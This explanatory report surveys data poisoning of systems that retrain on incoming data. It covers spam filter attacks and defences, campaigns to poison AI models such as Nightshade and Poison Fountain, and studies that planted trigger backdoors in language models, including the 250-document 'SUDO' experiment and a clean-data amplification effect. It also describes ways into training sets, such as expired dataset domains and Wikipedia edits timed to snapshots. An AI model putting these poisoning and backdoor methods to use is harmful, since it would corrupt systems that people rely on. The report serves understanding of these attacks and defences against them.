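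Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied an attacker who changes the labels but not the examples. They found that a model is easier to mislead when it learns from small batches. By their formula, for one setting of the attacker's costs, a simple model gets 75% of the way to the attacker's goal if it learns from one example at a time, 55% with batches of ten, and 50% with very large batches. The attacker in this calculation looks only one step ahead. That strategy failed in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but here the attacker came close to the best possible result by adjusting how much weight to give the next step.

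When the attacker wanted the model to give the opposite of every correct answer and the batches were very large, accuracy held up as the attack grew stronger until the model was halfway to the attacker's goal, then collapsed. Larger neural networks trained on images showed broadly similar behaviour.

### The cost of forgetting

A system has to forget old data to keep up with change. Suppose a detector has averaged a million past points when its users switch to new software, which moves normal traffic to a new centre. After another 100,000 points, the average has moved only about 9% of the way there, even if the detector accepts all the new traffic. In the meantime, the detector may flag many honest users. A detector that averages only the last 10,000 points would have caught up completely. But an attacker can move this short-term average just as easily, because the update rule treats honest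 change and deliberate manipulation the same way. Rubinstein and colleagues say this inability to tell the two apart is why detecting anomalies in changing traffic is so difficult.

Keeping old data protects a detector only if that data is clean. The detector that keeps all its data resists poisoning because it starts with n clean points. A rapidly shrinking learning rate also gives later data less and less influence, yet Wang and Chaudhuri found this setting the easiest to attack, because the attacker in their study could change the earliest examples. Resisters who hear about a system in its first weeks may therefore be able to poison it, while those who arrive a year later cannot.

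Long memory also slows recovery. If an attack shifts the centre of a 1,000-point window slightly and then stops, about 700 legitimate points will undo half the damage, provided the detector still accepts them. A detector that keeps every point must double its record to recover as much. A short window may therefore suit an operator who expects occasional bursts of poisoning, but a long one gives more protection against a brief attack that needs to succeed only once.

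Neither choice helps much against a large group that keeps poisoning the data, because the limit on how far the group can shift the model depends on its share of that data. To tell poisoning from legitimate change, the operator needs a reference that incoming data does not alter, such as a fixed set of trusted examples or a person who examines what the system now accepts.

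## Spam filters retrained on the mail they receive

Spammers have spent more than twenty years trying to defeat filters that retrain on the mail they receive. Spammers write much of that mail, and they can also open email accounts to vote on what counts as spam. But most of the people who label the mail want the filter to work, so spam filtering is a much better test of retraining under attack than Tay was.

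### How a word-based filter learns

SpamBayes, a free filter first released in 2002, learns by counting words in messages labelled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). It gives each word, w, a score:

score of w = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of ham containing w)

A score near 1 means the word appears almost only in spam, and one near 0 means it appears almost only in ham. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a few appearances are weak evidence. To judge a new message, it takes up to 150 words with the most extreme scores and combines them into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message ham if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

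Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. The word "meeting" appears in 50 of the spam messages and 500 of the ham, so it scores 0.09. A colleague's surname appears in five ham messages and no spam, so it scores 0 before the adjustment for rarity. If the filter then trains on 101 more spam messages that contain both words, the score for "meeting" rises only to 0.23, but the score for the surname rises to 0.95. A small amount of poison can therefore turn a rare word from evidence of ham into evidence of spam, and ordinary mail contains many rare words.

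### Attacks that make the filter block real mail

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes with messages that contained a whole dictionary (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). This dictionary attack was meant to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that its owner would switch it off, letting all the spam through. The researchers assumed that every attack message would be labeled "spam". That label is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack, though anyone who opened a message would see tens of thousands of unrelated words.

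Researchers trained the filter on 10,000 real emails, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, so 1% of the training messages were poisoned. The attack messages contained 90,000 words common on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The poisoned filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Attack messages that used words from a standard English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

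The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. At 2% of messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on how many words the filter learns from one message might therefore stop the simplest version. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to checks on message size, but they did not test this.

Their focused attack aims to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the email is likely to include, such as the competitor's name and products. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in the email changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 emails tested. (The researchers put the 300 messages at 16% of the original inbox, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) Partial guesses worked because the scores of correctly guessed words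 rose a lot, while those of the other words fell only slightly.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues also designed an admission check, Reject On Negative Impact, which measures whether training on a message makes the filter worse:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from a pool of existing mail.
2. Train a small filter on the 20 messages and count its errors on the 50.
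3. Train it again on the same 20 messages plus the new one, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat this with five different random draws and average the change in errors.
5. Keep the new message out of the training data if it causes too many extra errors.

The training set has only 20 messages, so adding one can change the error count a lot. In a set of 10,000, one more message would barely change it.

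The check caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message made the small filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 extra errors. The researchers called the experiment small and preliminary.

The check could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack makes the filter mishandle an email that has not arrived yet, and the 50 test messages may include nothing similar to that email. The check also tests messages one at a time, so it might miss attacks like the boiling-frog attacks, which were spread over many messages that each did little harm.

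It also has drawbacks. If the operator reuses the five starting filters, checking 10,000 messages takes 50,000 small retrainings and 2.5 million test classifications. That is feasible for a filter that only counts words, but would take a great deal of computation for a large neural network. The operator also needs a pool of correctly labelled mail that attackers have not reached. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is narrow, so a stricter limit would start to reject ordinary spam that the filter needs to learn from.

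A person training the filter by hand can do some of the same work. Van Gasse (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he thought he was already doing something similar "just intuitively" when he trained it.

Other defences train on the poisoned messages but try to limit the damage. Nelson and colleagues tried recalculating the cut-offs for "spam" and "ham" after each retraining. This stopped the filter from classifying legitimate mail as spam, but even when only 1% of the messages were poisoned, it moved almost all the real spam into "unsure". *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) had more success by modelling spam as several groups with different vocabularies. The dictionary-style messages formed their own group, the model of ordinary spam hardly changed, and accuracy stayed at about 90% however strong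 the attack. This probably works less well if the poison resembles ordinary spam.

### False votes at Gmail

Large email providers also let users correct the filter, which gives spammers a way to supply false labels. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes how Google kept a running reputation for each source of mail, based partly on clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Hearn, who had worked on Gmail's abuse team, explained in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014) that a reputation was a moving average between 0 and 100. Users' votes counted for much more than the filter's own verdicts, so that users could correct its mistakes. But accounts were free, so spammers could open their own, send spam to themselves and mark it "not spam", which Hearn said was "not a theoretical problem".

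As with the network detector, the attackers' share of the data limits how far they can push such an average. Suppose honest users would give a sender a reputation of 5 and every vote counts equally. Spammers would then have to cast about 47% of the votes on that sender to raise its reputation to 50. That may be easier than it sounds, because Taylor and colleagues found that many users rarely or never voted.

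Unreported spam can also corrupt the training data. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that if fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the data as legitimate mail. To reduce this risk, Google used several rules of thumb to choose training messages. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that adding a few well-chosen words can get about half of blocked spam past a filter.

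In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) measured false voting at a large webmail provider over four months. Spammers were using networks of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own mail. The researchers wrote that these votes let spammers keep using the same internet addresses for longer. Existing detection methods missed the hijacked accounts, but a new method that grouped similar accounts identified 1.1 million suspected accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

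Elie Bursztein of Google described the best-known case in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). He wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say how many false reports the spammers sent, how much the filter changed, or whether more spam reached users.

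The case is therefore good evidence that people attack self-updating filters on purpose, but not that they succeed. Google has since reported that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware (Kumaran, 2022, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*; Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). This suggests that the attacks did no lasting damage, but a few bad days or a narrow attack that worked could easily go unnoticed in an overall figure.

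### Why large filters have survived

Gmail relies on several signals. Bursztein listed a reputation system, two types of classifier and some techniques that he kept secret. According to Hearn, an unknown internet address that sent a link with a bad reputation got a bad reputation too, and so did an unknown link sent from an address with a bad reputation. Spammers had to change every recognizable feature of their mail at once, because any feature they missed could expose the rest. They also had to include a link or some other way to reach their shop, or they would earn nothing.

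Google also limits how much influence outsiders can buy. Bursztein advised capping how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report. A cap does little against a million hijacked accounts, so providers also try to make accounts expensive. Hearn wrote that his team's work on sign-ups raised the black-market price of Gmail accounts from $25 per thousand to roughly $100. Above that price, spammers found it profitable to buy SIM cards in bulk to pass phone checks.

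Some senders get special treatment regardless of how users vote on their mail. Campbell (2026) reported on one such scheme in *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter*. Such an exemption protects a sender from hostile reports, but it also lets anyone who qualifies bypass the filter.

Gmail's first reputation system took hours to update, and spammers tried to finish their campaigns before it caught up. Google replaced it with one that recalculated scores continuously. No one could have reviewed each change, but the faster system was safer because honest users' votes took effect sooner. Unreviewed retraining therefore does not always favour the attacker. Bursztein still recommended checking new classifiers before release by running the old and new versions on the same traffic and testing the new one on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

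Microsoft's email service provides an example of correcting a model that went wrong without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, the service began quarantining legitimate messages from Gmail users as spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reported that Microsoft blamed a machine learning model and had gone back to the previous version by 1 May. A similar fault affected mail with links to the software company Adobe for two days that same week, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. Paubox reported that Microsoft was again releasing wrongly quarantined mail in February 2026.

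Monitoring detects a complete breakdown much faster. When an overload stopped Gmail from checking some mail for spam on 24 January 2026, automated monitoring alerted engineers within ten minutes, and they fixed the fault in just under five hours, according to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026). But a poisoned filter can keep running normally while misclassifying mail, so monitoring for technical faults may not detect it.

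Google now also uses AI to check what users report. Wen wrote that a new language model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. If the model assesses the reports independently, false votes should have less effect, but Google has not published a test of this. Ramírez (2026) reported in *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* that Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day.

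This protection may also keep some legitimate mail out of inboxes. The email company Validity found that the share of its tracked mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026, according to Alaa in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*. The drop could mean that Gmail is misfiling more wanted mail, or that it is getting better at catching unwanted bulk mail.

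### What a coercive operator would also have

A government could match Gmail's range of signals and might exceed it, since it may be able to link an account to a phone, a location and a legal identity. Hearn noted that many countries ban anonymous mobile numbers, so a phone check can reveal who owns an account. Someone who casts a false vote might then lose their freedom, not just a few cents. Either side could still get fake accounts. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* describes how an unknown attacker used 25,860 fraudulent accounts, thousands of them from the spam market, to disrupt political discussion on Twitter after a Russian parliamentary election.

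Resisters who only want to spoil the training data have nothing to sell, so they don't need a working link and can vary their messages more freely than spammers can.

A coercive operator would also find honest labels much harder to get. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, and most of them gain by reporting spam accurately. A police system gets no complaints from the people it misses, and those it wrongly flags may not know, may be afraid to complain, or may not be believed. The operator could trust its own officers or citizens who support it to label the data, but officers can label only a small fraction of it and supporters may report their personal enemies.

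The same shortage of honest reports would slow correction. A police force can store an old model as easily as Microsoft can, but it will restore that model only after noticing that the new one is wrong. Hiding the scores makes the system harder to poison, but it also prevents innocent people from pointing out its mistakes. Taylor and colleagues described a similar tradeoff in email, where sorting the spam folder by score would help users find misfiled mail but would also help spammers test their messages.

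## Campaigns to poison language and image models

Spammers attack filters for money, but some people try to poison AI models on principle. They object to AI companies training on their work without permission, or to AI itself. Their targets are commercial products rather than coercive AI, but like people under surveillance, they produce data that the operator collects, and they want the system to fail. They mostly target pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge collections of web pages or pictures. Users who vote on a chatbot's answers can influence only the later stages.

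### Altered pictures

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that researchers at the University of Chicago developed for artists. Both make small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says Nightshade's altered pictures look almost identical to the originals. Glaze is meant to stop image generators from copying an artist's style by making a model trained on the pictures learn a different style from the one people see. Nightshade teaches the model the wrong content, so that a request for a dog might eventually produce a cat.

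*Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the second program, describes its attacks as "prompt-specific" because each one targets a particular subject. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. The researchers added the pictures to the training data themselves, so the tests show what the pictures can do once a model trains on them, but not how often that happens to commercial models.

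The researchers hope that tools like Nightshade will encourage AI companies to negotiate licences for the pictures they use. The tools could do this without ruining any models, if companies found paying artists cheaper than cleaning the data.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain launched in early January 2026, according to *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). The project gives website owners links to hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to follow. The links lead to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and states a wish to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

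It is unclear who runs the campaign. An anonymous insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies. Landymore reports no measured effect on any model.

In *Poison Fountain*, a thread that atomic128 started on the programmers' forum Hacker News in January 2026, a commenter posted a sample of the code to show how hard the errors are to spot. The sample gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and subtracts a satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it. The subtraction would be easy to catch because it makes the program take the arcsine of a number greater than 1 and crash, so a company that runs code before training on it could reject the sample automatically. The wrong radius alone would be harder to catch, because the program would run and give a plausible answer.

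### False answers from live search

The Reddit community r/poisonai began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Its members post false stories in the hope that AI models will treat them as fact. In the best-known case, they claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a while, people who asked about Trump on DuckDuckGo could get an AI summary with the false claim that he was dead. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributed this partly to the campaign and partly to the AI's mistakes in combining sources.

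DuckDuckGo's language model almost certainly got the story from search results, although AdNews wrote that the model had "absorbed" it. Dellinger reported the false answer on 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death. He lists Claude 4.5 Haiku among the models that power DuckDuckGo's AI, and Anthropic released that model in 2025, before the Reddit community existed. A model that old can repeat the story only if the software finds the posts and supplies them with the user's question.

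A hoax in February 2026 worked the same way. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and two of Google's AI products were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. A day is far too short for several companies to retrain and release their models. When the journalist added "this is not satire" to the page, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a time, which suggests that they were reading the live page. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) nevertheless presented the hoax as a case of poisoned training data. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) gives another example, in which Google's AI Overviews described an invented cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese.

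These false pages are therefore junk rather than poisoning. By August, DuckDuckGo's summary appeared to have stopped repeating the rabies story. One way to tell junk from poisoning is to repeat the question with web search off. If a model trained after the hoax still gives the false answer, the hoax may have entered its training data.

Contaminated search results can still do harm, even if no model is retrained. A police officer who asked an AI search tool about a suspect could get a false answer. AI companies also have a commercial reason to fix the problem, because sellers use the same methods. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit community for biohackers to influence AI answers.

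### 250 documents

The best evidence on how little data it takes to poison a language model during pretraining comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

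The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

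Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Anthropic says the trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. The goal was to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger appeared but write normally otherwise.

To test this, the researchers had the models continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger. They measured the perplexity of the results, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about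 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, when the researchers trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

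Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds that the result may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

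### Why a backdoor is easier than general damage

A language model learns what usually follows a given piece of text. The trigger appears almost nowhere outside the poisoned documents, so gibberish follows it nearly every time it appears in the training data. Adding clean text barely changes this, because the clean text doesn't contain the trigger.

Making a model worse for everyone is much harder, because the model also learns from good examples of the same thing. If a company trains a model on 100 billion tokens of code, it would take about 600,000 poisoned documents of the average length in the study (1,680 tokens) to make up 1% of the code, and even 1% might do little harm.

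The study's results support this distinction, because the poisoned models wrote normally without the trigger even though the documents they had learned from were mostly gibberish. The study is therefore weak support for Poison Fountain, whose buggy code has no trigger. A commenter in atomic128's thread made a similar objection, asking how constantly changing poison could achieve a specific, measurable goal.

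Some targets fall between these two extremes. If there are only a few pages on a subject, a small number of false ones could outweigh them. Nightshade benefits from this too, because only a small part of the training data relates to any one prompt. TechRadar argues that models in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets than ChatGPT, because they often learn from narrower data with fewer security checks. Many coercive systems probably fit that description.

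### Getting data into the training set

Poisoned documents have no effect unless a company trains on them. Anthropic believes that getting them into training data has been a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do this that worked at the time.

The first attack exploited the way researchers shared large image datasets. A dataset such as LAION-400M was a list of web addresses and captions, and users had to download the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and put different pictures under the old captions. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domains and served no pictures from them, but counted more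 than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulated attack on their own copy of the dataset, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The second attack used Wikipedia, whose periodic snapshots many AI developers train on. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot schedule was so predictable that an attacker could have made a false edit just before the snapshot captured the page. The edit would then have stayed in that snapshot permanently.

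Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. After their warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added digital fingerprints that reveal whether a picture has changed. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking snapshots in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators had checked them.

Both attacks exploit the time between checking data and training on them. Someone who inspected every picture when the dataset was compiled would have approved the originals and missed the replacements. Human review helps only if the system trains on exactly what the reviewer saw.

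### How clean data can strengthen poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a large amount of clean data can strengthen the effect of poison, although an operator might expect it to dilute the poison.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up another model's habits from apparently unrelated data if both started out as the same model. Even so, a fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone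 had no such effect.

The same thing happened in a simple image classifier that wasn't learning from another model. The researchers took 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them all "7". After training, the classifier mistook other digits with the patch for a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

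The likely explanation is that clean data help the model to identify the trigger. Every poisoned list involves both a number task and the name Michael, so nothing in those data shows which of the two goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for L, the fraction of the habit that appears in conversations containing the trigger:

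L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 when combined with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

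These experiments used small models and artificial data, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. The attack also needed at least about 500 poisoned lists, regardless of the number of clean ones. But the results reveal a weakness in admission checks that train a test model on a suspicious batch by itself. An operator may find nothing wrong with that model, and the batch may still plant a backdoor once it joins the rest of the data. In a self-updating system, honest users could supply the clean examples that make the backdoor work.

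### Filtering and the campaigners' replies

AI companies filter and clean their data before training, which TechRadar considers a major obstacle to poisoning a commercial model. Anonymous commenters in the Hacker News thread wrote that the largest companies have big data-quality teams, which train small models to predict whether new data will improve a larger one. Companies can also reuse copies of the web they collected before the campaigns began.

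Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their data first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This also puts artists at a disadvantage, since a company can run a better detector on a picture years after copying it, when the artist can no longer change that copy.

Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements to its defences had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, but that it had taken no action against r/poisonai, where users post the rabies stories, because the community is "clearly satire". That may be a sensible rule for human readers, who will usually recognise the satire, but it leaves AI companies to filter out the stories themselves.

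Sympathisers in the thread replied that another language model generates Poison Fountain's code, so a list of known samples won't catch it all. They also argued that a filter strict enough to reject all the poison would discard too much useful data. One critic argued that the companies would carry on anyway and that the campaign would only make their models less safe. One commenter replied that making AI worse for any period would give people more time for other action, and another welcomed anything that made people trust chatbots less. Wilkowski doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

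Leading models have kept improving despite the campaigns, and are much better at writing code in December 2026 than they were in January, when Poison Fountain launched. The poison may still have slowed their progress, some of which comes from training that doesn't rely on new web pages. Better performance doesn't rule out a backdoor either, since the poisoned models that Souly and colleagues trained behaved normally until they were given the trigger.

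## Groups that coordinate their data: loans, CVs and playlists

Poison Fountain and r/poisonai encourage people to spread as much bad data as they can. A group can instead agree on one change it wants in a model and work out which data, true or false, would produce it. Researchers have simulated this for borrowers, freelancers and music fans, and calculated how many people it takes.

### Loans chosen to retrain a bank's model

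In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) proposed "Protective Optimization Technologies", tools that let people change a harmful system from outside without the operator's help. They argue that research on fair algorithms usually relies on the operator to fix the harm, and the operator may not want to. Some systems also do harm even when they treat everyone equally. For example, face recognition surveillance that works equally well on every skin colour still reduces everyone's privacy.

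Some of these tools don't poison anything. In one case study, researchers examined how Leonia, New Jersey, could slow its own streets so that the navigation app Waze stops sending highway traffic through the town. They calculated that making selected streets take up to 75% longer to drive along would keep the traffic out until the average highway speed fell to 19 mph, rather than 31 mph without the slowdown. This wouldn't change how Waze chooses routes, and the drivers might go through the next town instead.

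The other case study does use poisoning. A bank's model predicts who will repay a loan, and it retrains as new results come in. It refuses some applicants who have little money in their accounts but would have repaid. A group of other borrowers takes out and repays loans chosen to teach the model to treat those applicants better.

The researchers simulated this with 1,000 German loan records. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted facts about each applicant, on 800 of them. To choose the group's loans, they took repaid loans from people outside the target group and generated every feasible variation. They discarded any loan that the bank's current model would refuse, because the group couldn't take it out. They added each remaining loan to the data by itself, retrained the model, and scored the loan by how much the model's errors on the target group fell,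 with a penalty for changing decisions about anyone else. The group took the loans that scored best.

Adding ten loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine. When unrelated borrowers also took out loans before the bank retrained, the reduction was seven. Wrongful refusals of other applicants stayed the same on average.

But the bank also granted more loans to people who could not repay them. These errors rose sharply with the seventh added loan, when the group's data began to change how the model treated the purpose of a loan. The group could have avoided the jump by stopping at six, but only if it had known where the jump was. Kulynych and colleagues add that easier access to expensive credit can leave poor borrowers worse off in the long run.

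In the simulation, the group could see the bank's training data and retrain its model at will. Kulynych and colleagues consider this reasonable because poisoning designed for one model often works on another, especially if the models are simple, but they did not test whether theirs does. A fair test would choose the loans using a different sample of borrowers, then add those loans to the bank's data. Some of the benefit would probably disappear, because the method picks the loans that happen to work best on the data used to choose them.

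A real bank would also have far more data. Logistic regression weighs each example against all the others, so a group targeting a bank with 800,000 past loans might need to add about 10,000 loans, not ten. The group would pay interest on all of them and might wait years for the bank to record them as repaid.

One advantage of the method over most poisoning is that every added record is true. A loan officer who inspected all ten would find real borrowers who had paid on time.

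### How many people a signal needs

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general theory, in which the group does not need to see the operator's model. Members add a shared signal to their data, such as unusual formatting in a CV, and attach an agreed label, so that the retrained model will give that label to anything that carries the signal. This is technically a backdoor, but Hardt and colleagues do not regard it as an attack, because the members are users pursuing their own legitimate interests.

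Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the simplest form of the result:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

Here α is the fraction of people who take part, and ξ is the fraction of ordinary data that already carries the signal. S(α) is the group's success rate, the probability that the model gives the chosen label to a random person's data after that person adds the signal. The formula gives the minimum success rate, so the actual rate may be higher.

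Suppose a platform has a million users and 10,000 of them take part, so α is 0.01. If one in 1,000 of the other users' CVs already contains the signal, ξ is 0.001, and 990 ordinary CVs contain it, compared with the group's 10,000. The success rate is then at least 1 − 990/10,000, or 90.1%. The other 989,010 CVs don't contain the signal, so they don't affect this bound.

The table shows how many of the million users must take part to guarantee a success rate of 90%.

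| Ordinary data that already carries the signal | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,901 |
| 1 in 100 | 90,909 |
| 1 in 5 | 666,667 |
| All of it | 909,091 |

The last row describes general damage, where the group competes with every honest example.

These figures assume the worst case, in which all the ordinary examples with the signal have the same rival label. The full formula multiplies ξ by Δ, the gap between the most common rival label and the group's label among those examples. If the split is 55% to 45%, Δ is 0.1, and the number in the last row falls to 500,000. The group's task is therefore easier where the operator's data were already ambiguous.

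If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is zero and the formula guarantees that a group of any size will succeed. That fits the finding that 250 poisoned documents worked against language models of very different sizes. But the formula cannot explain why 100 documents failed, because it assumes the model learns perfectly no matter how few examples it gets.

Real models are imperfect, which weakens the guarantee. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of their analysis in August 2024. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates the corrected version. By that formula, the guarantee in the example falls from 90.1% to 87.6% if the model is the best fit to data that differ from the real data by up to 10%.

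The group loses much more if its members can't choose their labels. In that case, only members who already have the desired label add the signal, and the formula for a perfect model becomes:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(p × α)) × ξ

Here, p is the lowest probability of the desired label across all kinds of example. If p is 0.1, the same 10,000 users are guaranteed a success rate of only 10%. To guarantee 90%, the group would need 90,000 people, about nine times as many as when members choose their own labels.

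A group might also want the model to ignore something, such as a sensitive demographic detail. Members would give their own examples the label that would be most likely if that detail were unknown. The number of people needed depends on how much the detail changes the probability of a label. If the change is typically five percentage points, half of all users must take part to guarantee 90% success. Teaching a police model to ignore people's neighbourhoods would therefore require mass participation by people who could set their own labels.

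### Dashes in CVs

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 CVs from a website for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to tag each CV with up to ten computing skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with different settings. The signal was a rare dash character, inserted every 20 words.

When the group could change both text and labels, it reliably controlled the model's output by altering well under 0.5% of the CVs, or fewer than 125. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the CVs that already had the desired tag, or 1% to 5% of the whole set. Even then, the model added the tag to its list but did not consistently rank it first.

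The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered, but the group did better when the model trained for longer, because a well-trained model picks up rare patterns more reliably. The group also got its tag ranked first more often when the researchers replaced some of the other labels with random ones, which weakened the competing evidence. A police system trained on carelessly labelled data might be easier to steer for the same reason.

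To measure success, the researchers put the dash into every test CV. The backdoor helps only freelancers who know about it, whereas the borrowers in the loan simulation helped people who had taken no part.

### A song after the rarest song

Music fans can influence what a streaming service recommends to other people. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who want a service to recommend a new song. Each fan adds the song to one playlist. The service's model learns which songs tend to follow which, and uses this to suggest songs that continue other users' playlists.

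The researchers took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used and trained it on a million playlists from Spotify users. Adding the song at a fixed position early in every playlist achieved almost nothing, because a song gets recommended only if it ranks near the top for a particular playlist, and scattered placements never got it there. Small groups did best by adding it straight after the rarest song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that rare song, so one example can be enough to determine what the model recommends after it. The rare-signal principle applies here too, except that the signal is a song that other listeners may also have in their playlists.

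A group with 0.025% of the playlists got its song recommended for up to about 0.6% of playlists. That is 25 times as often as its share of the training data would suggest, and 40 times as often as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. Groups with about 2% of the playlists did better by placing the song just before popular ones, which got it recommended for about 20% of playlists.

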